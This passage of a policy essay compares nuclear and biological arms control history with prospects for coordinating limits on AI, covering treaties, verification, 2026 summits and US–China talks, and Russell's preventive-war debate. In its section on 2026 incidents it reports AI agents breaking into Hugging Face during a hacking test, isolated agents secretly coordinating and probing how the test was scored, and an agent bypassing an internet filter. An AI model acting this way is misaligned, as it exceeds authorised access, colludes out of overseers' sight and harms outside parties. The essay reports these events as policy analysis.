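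Smaller steps would not easily have solved this. Two countries with a thousand bombs each can both scrap a hundred and check that the other has done so, but the United States had fewer than 20 bombs even in 1947, and the Soviet Union had none. The Americans also did not want to reveal how few they had, because that would have helped the Soviets.

Much of the argument was about the veto. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant, and suggest that Baruch had made so much of it in public that he could no longer compromise. The case for irrelevance is convincing for punishments but less so for inspections, because nobody would go to war over one cancelled visit, and a state with a veto could therefore have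 blocked visit after visit. A Mexican amendment in a United Nations (1946) record of the talks would also have stopped governments from using a veto to obstruct inspection.

Secrecy was a harder problem. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have revealed where the Soviet plants were, at a time when some American generals and columnists wanted a preventive war. Openness might also have weakened Stalin's hold on his country. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

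By then Stalin had also committed himself to a bomb. Ten months before Baruch spoke, he had put Lavrentiy Beria, the head of his secret police, in charge of a special committee to build it. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's history of the Soviet test site gives the date as 20 August 1945. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either.

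Gromyko was probably right about Truman's government. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb because the shrinking post-war army could not defend Europe without it. They also did not believe the Franck committee's warning that the American monopoly could end as early as 1948 or 1949. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought that the Soviet Union lacked the high-grade uranium and the industrial skill, and one war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

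### Was success ever possible?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They think clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. Success would have required a very different history, such as one in which the Soviet Union was content with junior status, perhaps because Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945. They also list fewer conflicts over Europe and Asia, leaders who cared far more about the distant future, equal military strength, or an American attack that stopped the Soviet programme.

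They are careful not to claim too much from one case, and they had far more American than Soviet history to work from. Their verdict is strongest against the Baruch Plan itself, which proposed to abolish atomic weapons and put the atomic industry under international ownership. It is weaker against a modest agreement, since nobody seriously tried one, and their list does not include an early approach like Bohr's.

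The item about equal strength fits Russell's remarks about missiles in 1961, which implied that the years of the American nuclear monopoly were a poor time to negotiate. The Soviet test of 1949 ended the chance to place every bomb under a single authority before a second country had any, but it may have made other agreements easier.

### What rivals agreed on later

The first big agreement addressed fallout from nuclear tests. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and the following month the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for an end to testing. The nuclear powers began negotiating a complete ban in 1958 but could not agree on inspections. An underground explosion can look like a small earthquake on distant instruments, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. By early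 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year, but the Soviet Union would allow only three.

The United States and the Soviet Union reached agreement on the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 by leaving out underground tests. The treaty prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Once the negotiators had narrowed the ban, they finished in less than two weeks. It also helped that the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments nine months earlier. Fallout declined, but both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

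In 1958, Ireland proposed an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states kept theirs and promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, while the others promised not to acquire any. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, account for nuclear material in the states without weapons, much as the Franck committee had suggested. Los Alamos National Laboratory counts such safeguards as part of the Baruch Plan's legacy.

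The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has not stopped every country from pursuing nuclear weapons. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Still, the treaty deserves part of the credit for the fact that only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s.

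Limits on the superpowers' own arsenals took longest. The SALT agreements of the 1970s did not reduce the arsenals much, but *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, argues that they prepared the way for later treaties that did. START I, signed in 1991, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 long-range warheads each under its counting rules. Its successor, New START, set the limit at 1,550 deployed warheads.

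These treaties combined satellite photographs and exchanges of data with visits at short notice. Under New START, a base commander had to state how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors could pick one missile and count. If one missile in ten secretly carried an extra warhead, a single random check would have a 10 percent chance of exposing the fraud, and ten checks would have a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Inspectors might well miss a very small fraud, but it would hardly matter.

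The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but includes no inspections. Britain proposed it in 1968, and President Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought such weapons had little military value. A state that suspects another of breaking the convention can complain to the Security Council, but the accused may have a veto there, which Baruch had wanted to avoid.

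The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian institutes that developed germs as weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

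Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would not catch determined cheats and might expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Inspection had divided the Americans and the Soviets in 1946 for similar reasons, although this time the Americans objected.

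| Case | From warning to agreement | Means of verification | Compliance | What it actually limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | No agreement; the monopoly lasted 4 years | Ownership by an international authority, with inspections | None to judge | Nothing |
| Partial Test Ban | 9 years (1954–63) | Each side's own instruments | Good among members, but France and China stayed out and tested in the air for years | Fallout, not the number of tests or bombs |
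| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 10 years (1958–68) | Inspectors who account for nuclear material | Mostly good, with serious exceptions in Iraq and North Korea | The number of nuclear states, not the existing arsenals |
| START treaties | 46 years (1945–91) | Satellites, shared data, visits to bases | Mostly good until Russia suspended New START in 2023 | Long-range warheads and the missiles and bombers that carry them |
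| Biological Weapons Convention | 4 years (1968–72) | None | Secret Soviet violation for about 20 years | In law, all biological weapons; in practice, not the Soviet programme |

The starting dates are debatable. The START figure is measured from the Franck committee's warning of an arms race, but it would be only nine years if measured from the opening of the START talks in 1982. For biological weapons, counting from the 1925 ban on their use would raise the figure from four years to 47.

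### What separates success from failure

Negotiating quickly did not produce good treaties. By the dates in the table, governments agreed fastest on biological weapons, largely because they left out inspections, which take longest to negotiate. The test ban was also quick in the end, but only after negotiators had failed for years and learned which part of the problem they could solve.

The nuclear treaties that worked required less than the Baruch Plan would have, and each left the main powers with the weapons they relied on most. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) similarly concludes from the Baruch Plan that partial and targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a single powerful monopoly.

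Partial limits are also easier to verify, because inspectors can miss a small violation without serious consequences. A country that hid ten warheads under New START would have exceeded its limit by 0.6 percent, which would hardly have changed the outcome of a war. The Baruch Plan would have needed nearly perfect inspectors, because its limit was zero and a country that hid ten bombs would have been the only one that had any.

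Rough equality mattered most for START. Each side gave up the same kind of weapons at the same time, so neither would have been helpless if the other had stopped halfway. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, is openly unequal, but it offered states without nuclear weapons help with nuclear power and some assurance that their neighbours would not acquire them.

Late agreements were still a poor substitute for an early one. Zaidi and Dafoe count fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959, and people lived with the danger of accidental war for decades while diplomats worked towards START. Such treaties also don't last for ever. Inspections under New START stopped during the Covid pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

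### What is different about AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews comparisons between AI and nuclear technology and finds that researchers tend to treat the Baruch Plan as a warning, though some have revived the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control for AI. Zaidi and Dafoe recommend studying how people reasoned and bargained in the 1940s as well as the outcome, and they list many ways AI differs from nuclear technology.

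One obstacle to an AI agreement is that private companies develop the technology. In 1946 a president could stop bomb production by giving an order, because the government owned the plants. With AI, each government would first have to control its own companies and then convince its rival that it had done so. Chesterman adds that bodies like the United Nations are often ill-suited to giving companies a direct part, and often vehemently opposed to it. Companies will also want to protect trade secrets from inspectors, a concern that helped defeat inspections for biological weapons.

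Copying is a more basic difficulty. The Franck committee's bookkeeping makes sense because a pound of uranium can be in only one place, so the totals no longer match if it goes missing. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. Chesterman describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques that use specific materials found only in some parts of the world. Trained models don't fit that description, but AI chips come closer, so inspectors could track them much as they do uranium. That would help only before anyone trains a dangerous model. Afterwards, controlling the model would be more like controlling biological weapons, which a state can hide in ordinary laboratories and regrow from a small sample.

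AI also gives fewer signs that outsiders can recognise. Instruments thousands of miles away can detect an atmospheric nuclear test. A satellite can photograph a large data centre, but the picture does not show whether the chips inside are training a banned model or answering customers' questions. Negotiators in 1963 had the same problem with underground tests and left them out of the treaty. An AI treaty that did the same would leave out the training runs it was supposed to limit. To check those, someone has to get inside the building or put trusted equipment there, as Scher and colleagues propose.

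On the assumptions used earlier, about 8,000 hidden H100 chips could train a dangerous model in a year, so those inspectors could miss only 0.04 percent of a world total of 20 million. That is a much smaller margin than under New START. If the model needed ten times as much computation, the margin would be 0.4 percent, which is closer to the nuclear case. But unlike a hidden warhead, a hidden cluster has to run for months to be of any use, so inspectors and informants would have more time to find it.

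Limits on compute could be out of date before rivals agree on them. The test ban took nine years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, it falls by a factor of nearly 20,000 in nine years. A model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP at the first warning would need about 5 × 10²¹ when the treaty was ready, less than the 10²² at which their draft treaty begins to require approval. The Biological Weapons Convention took four years to agree, and in that time the requirement would fall to about 1.2 × 10²⁴, just above the draft's legal limit. The treaty itself would have to include rules for revising its limits, since negotiators could not expect to reach a new agreement each time.

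Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that extra nuclear weapons add much less once a country is certain it can strike back after an attack, so it can accept a cap on them. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful, so rivals would find it harder to settle for equality, and a hidden lead might be decisive. But they thought in 2021 that agreement on AI had an advantage, because the great powers were less directly opposed, and knew more about one another, than the United States and the Soviet Union were in 1946.

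On this record, rivals are more likely to start with a narrow AI agreement than with a general halt, perhaps by declaring their largest data centres and letting one another check the list. They could negotiate a narrow agreement sooner, but the danger might shift to whatever it left out, just as nuclear testing moved underground after a treaty banned it elsewhere. For example, limits only on large data centres would give developers a strong reason to learn to train models across many small ones.

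## Whether governments and companies are willing to coordinate

Nothing technical stops the United States and China from exchanging lists of their largest data centres, so whether they do depends mainly on whether they want to. Barnett's definition of an open window deliberately leaves out willingness, because he asks only what governments could do if they came to think it necessary. The record since 2023 gives some evidence of what governments and companies want, though they have said much more than they have done.

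A government can sign a statement without wanting what it describes. Opening data centres to a rival's inspectors is harder to do insincerely, so it is better evidence of willingness than several declarations. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks a government is as likely as not to accept real limits. If every willing government would sign a statement, and four out of five unwilling ones would too, a signature should raise the observer's estimate that the government is willing from 50 percent to only 56 percent. If half of willing governments would admit inspectors, but only one in twenty unwilling ones would, admitting them should raise the estimate from 50 percent to 91 percent.

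### From Bletchley to Paris

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The declaration recognised that the most capable AI models might cause catastrophic harm, but it set no limits on anyone.

The cooperative mood of the Bletchley summit did not last. Chesterman (2026) recalls in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that the summit led governments on several continents to set up AI safety institutes. Within two years, Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, and the Paris summit of February 2025 had replaced "safety" with "action" in its title. Many attendees thought the Paris summit was more like a trade show, and the United States and Britain did not sign its final declaration.

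Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that about a hundred countries had joined none of the seven most important international AI initiatives, and only the seven members of the G7 had joined all of them. He writes that when the UN discussed the matter that year, there was neither the appetite nor the money for an ambitious new institution.

### The breach and the pauses

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. In August, METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

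Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. This made it hard to argue that governments could simply rely on developers to notice when something went wrong.

The companies then stopped some of their own work. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes a two-week pause in part of its training and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August. After its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

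In September an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training. The company said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

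These pauses show that a company can stop training when it wants to. They are weaker evidence of willingness to coordinate, because each company decided alone when to stop and what was safe enough to restart. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between its two pauses. A company whose agents have just attacked an outside party has ordinary legal and commercial reasons to pause, whatever it thinks about the pace of AI in general.

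### Amodei's proposal and his rivals' replies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed three steps. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate the pace of its progress, and governments would cooperate globally. He committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its competitors did.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, agreed that frontier development needed pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). Elon Musk, who also owns an AI company, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*,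 2026).

Only the second step of the plan is a slowdown, since evaluators can monitor a company that is working at full speed. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) applied the term to the whole plan two days after the essay appeared. Anthropic and OpenAI separately promised to take the first step, which would not put either company behind the other, and left the second, which might, for a later agreement. The race dynamic would lead us to expect this even if both companies sincerely want to slow down. An agreement between competitors to release products more slowly might also look like illegal collusion unless a government approved it.

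Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has sounded different from Zuckerberg. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November Wang published an essay warning against a "handover" of society to AI and urging researchers to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development before 2027.

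### What governments said in September

AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly, which began nine weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) lists what happened. On 21 September, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that AI safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. On 22 September, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". On 23 September, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

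At the same meeting, President Trump rejected any international scheme for governing AI. Later that week he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

Trump has refused to slow AI development, but on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court could enforce it. The accord is compatible with his refusal, because a company could keep every promise in it without delaying a model's training or making the model smaller.

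Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, thought the week's statements were welcome but insufficient. He wants every country to license AI systems before companies develop or release them, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement. These would all be national laws, but he would give them some effect abroad by having each country bar companies that broke the rules from its market.

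### The American and Chinese dialogue

The most promising development was between the United States and China, the two governments whose agreement matters most. Their officials held their first dialogue on AI in September during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue it and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

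China and the United States described the result differently. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead. The missing details matter more than the name. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not explain which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

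The channel is meant for cases like the Hugging Face breach. If American AI agents escaped from a test and got into a Chinese power company's computers, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and have to decide whether it was an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it had not attacked deliberately.

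A government that had attacked on purpose would also say it was an accident, so the calling government would need to provide, within hours, evidence that a guilty one would find difficult to fake, such as detailed records of the test. This would reveal how the calling government's companies test their best models, so even a modest hotline needs some of the openness that verification would require.

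Chinese officials seem to have understood this. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprints an article from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, on what China and the US might discuss in their November AI talks. It suggests that they first agree on what counts as a serious risk, then settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't. A rule with a deadline and a penalty would create an obligation, unlike the promise made in September.

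### Whether the November exchange took place

American officials gave different impressions of the talks even before the date arrived. On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been technical-level talks but there was nothing to announce, and called the matter "a work in progress" (Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)). The same day, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He also spoke of keeping human judgement in command of the technology, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

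Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said on television that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA points out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's foreign ministry said both countries should keep AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

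In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans would keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The new understanding seems to cover more decisions, but it is less specific about what each side must do. If a commander approves a drone operation at nine o'clock and the drones select forty targets over the next hour, it is unclear whether a human was involved in the decision. Centrum.cz raises this question, and neither government has answered it.

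UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next AI dialogue, a separate meeting of officials that would again be part of the trade talks. It is unconfirmed whether that meeting took place. The leaders kept the September promise in Shenzhen if it referred to any exchange about AI, but if it referred to the officials' dialogue, it is not yet clear whether they kept it.

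Holding the AI dialogue within the trade talks avoids the need for a new forum that one side might refuse to join, because trade officials already meet regularly. But AI safety may become something to bargain with, and a dispute over tariffs could end the discussion of runaway agents. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

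### Statements, promises and rules

| Step | Kind | Who can check compliance | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Statement | Nobody | Nothing |
| Declaration by 22 countries, September 2026 | Statement | Nobody | Nothing specific |
| Trump and Xi on military AI, November 2026 | Unwritten statement | No method announced | Perhaps some military decisions |
| Company pauses, August and September 2026 | Voluntary, by each company alone | The company itself | Some training, temporarily |
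| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary commitment | The evaluators | Nothing directly |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitment | An outside auditor | Nothing directly |
| US–China incident channel | Commitment without published rules | Each government, if it learns of an unreported incident | Nothing |
| American restrictions on chips, rented computing and DeepSeek | Binding rules, by one government | American officials | Chinese access to computing, and Chinese sales |

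Coordinated control requires verified limits that rivals accept together, and none of these is such a limit. The only binding rules in the table are ones a government imposed on its rival. In October the United States ordered its civilian agencies to remove the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from their systems, as Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) reports. It has also restricted how Chinese organisations rent advanced chips in data centres abroad, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

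So governments can write binding rules about AI quickly when they want to, but they have been unwilling to bind themselves. These restrictions may also make it harder for the United States and China to agree on joint limits. On 1 December China's commerce ministry said the American rules on chips and remote computing were meant to suppress Chinese AI (蕭, in *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*). Treaty proposals like the one from Scher and colleagues rely on counting and capping computing power. A government that already sees such caps as a weapon will want strong evidence that the next one would apply equally to the United States.

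### Did the shock open a window?

Yuyuan Tantian claims in an article that a "policy window" has opened, that both sides are willing to cooperate and that the only question is how. The account may be conveying the mood Beijing wanted foreigners to see, but it says its optimism comes from talking to people on both sides, including a former OpenAI engineer and a California state senator.

Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions need a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency "emerged from the shadows of Hiroshima and Nagasaki". If he is right, the Hugging Face breach might have made governments and companies willing to coordinate after three years of summits had failed to.

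But the atomic agency opened twelve years after Hiroshima, and the more ambitious Baruch Plan failed within months of being proposed, while memories of the bombing were still fresh. The breach was also tiny compared with any of Chesterman's examples. His list includes only crises that led to institutions, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a crisis produces none. He also thinks AI is a fast-moving challenge on which there is no consensus and even less willingness to act together.

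The shock seems to have most affected those with the least power to impose limits on both leading countries. Companies paused, the UN Secretary-General asked for pacing, and 22 mostly smaller countries signed a declaration. Trump's position barely changed. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", though he also said the technology had "some bad elements" (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)).

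A worse accident might still change his mind, or his successor's. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that he expects military AI to keep making fatal mistakes "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". That would be a dangerous way to gain political will, because some accidents bad enough to persuade everyone might also be irreversible.

### Who gains from pacing?

A more suspicious reading is that the leading companies ask for rules because rules protect them. A required audit costing $20 million a year would take up 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, but 20 percent for a start-up that brings in $100 million. If the leaders also agreed to slow down together, each could spend less without falling behind the others.

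Chesterman lends some support to the suspicion by observing that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory "even as they oppose any specific proposals in practice". The September promises are consistent with this, because nothing Anthropic or OpenAI offered would have stopped either company from training its next model.

Yet the companies did sacrifice something by pausing. OpenAI gave up a planned release and stopped training its best models while others continued, which is a lot to give up just to improve a reputation. Mixed motives are also common. A company can sincerely fear its own product and still prefer a rule that hurts a smaller competitor more. The companies would be easier to judge if legislators proposed a particular law that would delay their most valuable models, because the companies would then have to support or oppose it.

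### Too weak to bind, or a beginning?

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thinks Trump agreed to talk partly out of confidence that the United States is ahead. If so, the United States might become less willing to talk as its lead shrinks. According to Global Times, Stanford University's AI Index found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent in the Arena ratings in March 2026. Those ratings are based on which answers users prefer, so they may not reflect the lead in military or dangerous capabilities, but the gap is small enough that a president could lose confidence in the American lead.

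Weak cooperation can still be useful. American and Chinese officers met twice in November to discuss crisis communication and unsafe encounters between their forces, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Such meetings can keep a collision between warships from becoming a battle, even though they do not reduce the number of warships. A similar channel for AI incidents could keep an escaped agent from starting a conflict, and the officials who run it would learn what their counterparts can and cannot disclose. The SALT agreements of the 1970s also limited little, but they helped later negotiators.

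The military talks also show how slowly such cooperation can move. Beijing revealed in September that the two armed forces were preparing a memorandum on preventing accidents. They were still working on it in November, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. If one government can argue for months over an uncontroversial document, a compute treaty will take far longer, and that time is part of *L*, the time needed to build controls.

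### The case against any slowdown

Beyond objecting to the design of the present proposals, Trump fears that regulation would destroy the potential of AI, which he calls the greatest technological change since the Industrial Revolution. According to TechRadar, Bessent argues on security grounds that American laboratories must keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. American officials have also pointed to reports that people have used some Chinese AI tools in cyberattacks.

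This is a serious argument against slowing down alone, but not against slowing down jointly, with effective checks. Chinese officials could make the same argument about American agents that have already broken into other people's computers.

China is hardly asking for a slowdown either. When Xi talks about cooperation, he mostly means access to AI. He has urged countries to take advantage of open-source AI, offered to help poorer ones build their own, and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". Many developing countries will find this more attractive than a treaty that halts frontier development while only two countries lead it. But releasing models openly conflicts with controlling dangerous ones, because nobody can recall published weights.

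### What middle powers could do

If neither leading government wants limits, others might try to impose them. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who look to India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union. They want these middle powers to admit AI systems to their combined markets only if the systems have passed pre-release tests and independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and an incident-monitoring system. LaForge and Orr suggest that they agree on a common programme, with red lines for the most advanced AI, before the Geneva AI summit in June 2027. More than 30 political leaders have already endorsed a call for an international AI agency.

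A coalition of governments can use access to its markets to make a company comply only if leaving those markets would cost the company more than complying. Suppose an American company earns $50 billion a year, including $15 billion from the coalition's markets, and the required tests and the delay they cause would cost it $6 billion a year. It would comply even if countries accounting for half of the $15 billion left the coalition, because it would still have $7.5 billion to lose. If countries accounting for two-thirds left, it would have only $5 billion to lose and would do better to leave the remaining markets. A demand to stop training frontier models might cost it $40 billion, which is more than it would lose by leaving even if the whole coalition held together. These figures are invented, but they suggest that market access can secure testing and disclosure much more easily than a halt.

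The strategy has weaknesses. A military AI system does not need foreign customers. Neither does a company that gives away its model's weights, which people in the coalition's countries could download despite a ban on sales. Trump has said of attempts to control AI that "we won't allow that to happen", so the US government might respond to a closed market with tariffs. The coalition's governments would also be denying their own hospitals and businesses the best tools, so each would be tempted to leave the ban to its neighbours.

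Still, middle powers can start requiring tests without American or Chinese permission, and a company that has built a testing process for a third of its customers may find it cheaper to use the same process for everyone. American states could add to the pressure. Jerry McNerney, the California senator who spoke to Yuyuan Tantian, thinks his state could start building trust and setting rules with China while the federal government moves slowly. A common test that companies must pass before they sell would be a more realistic aim for Geneva than a red line that the two leading powers have not agreed to respect.

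## Whether hurried control would be worse than delay

LaForge and Orr want middle powers to threaten AI companies with the loss of a market. Between 1945 and 1949, while only the United States had atomic bombs, Russell repeatedly argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war. He thought a war fought then would be short and a later one would destroy civilisation.

### Russell's ultimatum

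In his first article on the bomb, Russell raised forced disarmament, which he thought might take "one or two wars", all of them brief. He feared that respect for international justice would hold Washington back. On 1 September 1945 he wrote to Gamel Brenan that only an American war on Russia could save the world, but that he would not dream of advocating one. Seven weeks later, in the magazine *Cavalcade*, he proposed a confederation that the Soviet Union would have to join. If it still refused after time to reflect, he thought war would be justified and a pretext would be easy to find.

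In *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, Perkins (1994) traces more than a dozen public statements by Russell on Russia and war between 1945 and 1948. In December 1947 Russell suggested that a Western alliance should tell Russia, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you", and he was inclined to think that Russia would give in. He lost this confidence in early 1948, after the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia and continued Soviet opposition to the Baruch Plan. That May he wrote to an American correspondent, Walter Marseille, that he did not think the Russians would yield without war, but he still supported the threat.

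In November 1948 Russell told an audience at Westminster School that if Soviet aggression continued, the West could fight before Russia had the bomb, fight afterwards, or submit. He dismissed submission and said the choice between the other two was clear. When newspapers reported that he wanted war, he denied having urged an immediate one.

In 1953 Russell called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". Marseille published Russell's letter to him the following year. When asked about the story on the BBC in 1959, Russell said it was entirely true and that he did not repent. In his autobiography he blamed his earlier denials on a bad memory. Perkins finds this hard to believe, because the 1953 denial mentioned a 1951 letter in which Russell had admitted hoping that threats would work. Perkins suspects Russell wanted to draw attention away from the Marseille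 letter, which could have damaged his standing in the peace movement.

### Was a threat of war a call for war?

Perkins thinks it matters whether Russell expected the Soviet Union to give in. On his reading, Russell never called for war outright, and until 1948 he publicly recommended a threat he thought would succeed. The Marseille letter is the only place where Russell clearly recommended a threat he expected to fail.

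Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, sees little difference between an outright call for war and an ultimatum demanding that the Soviet Union give up its sovereignty. Perkins answers that the Soviet Union would have lost only the right to arm and make war, and could have stayed socialist.

Lackey (1996), in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, imagines a man who has resolved to murder the next girl he meets in a polka-dot dress. Lackey argues that the man is no less wicked for thinking he probably won't meet one, and that the danger to others depends on how common such dresses really are. Perkins (1996), in *Response to Lackey on "Conditional Preventive War"*, replies that a man who is 95 percent sure of meeting one is surely worse. Perkins also thinks Russell was more like someone who accepts a slight risk of killing to prevent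 a near-certain massacre.

Perkins argues better about how much to blame Russell, but Lackey argues better about policy. A government considering an ultimatum needs to know how likely war is, and its optimism does not make war less likely. Lackey adds that Stalin would have given in only if he believed the threat, and would probably have believed it only if President Truman had committed himself publicly and irrevocably. The ultimatum would therefore have been either a useless bluff or a commitment to kill a great many Russians.

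Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, compares Russell to a police officer who threatens a suspect with the death penalty, wanting a confession rather than an execution. This is a fair account of Russell's motives, but if the suspect stays silent, the threat may still end in an execution. Blitz also criticises Russell for ignoring the American diplomat George Kennan, who warned that threats could leave the Soviet government unable to give way without humiliation, even when giving way was the sensible choice. If Kennan was right, an ultimatum would have made war more likely.

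### When a brief war looks cheap

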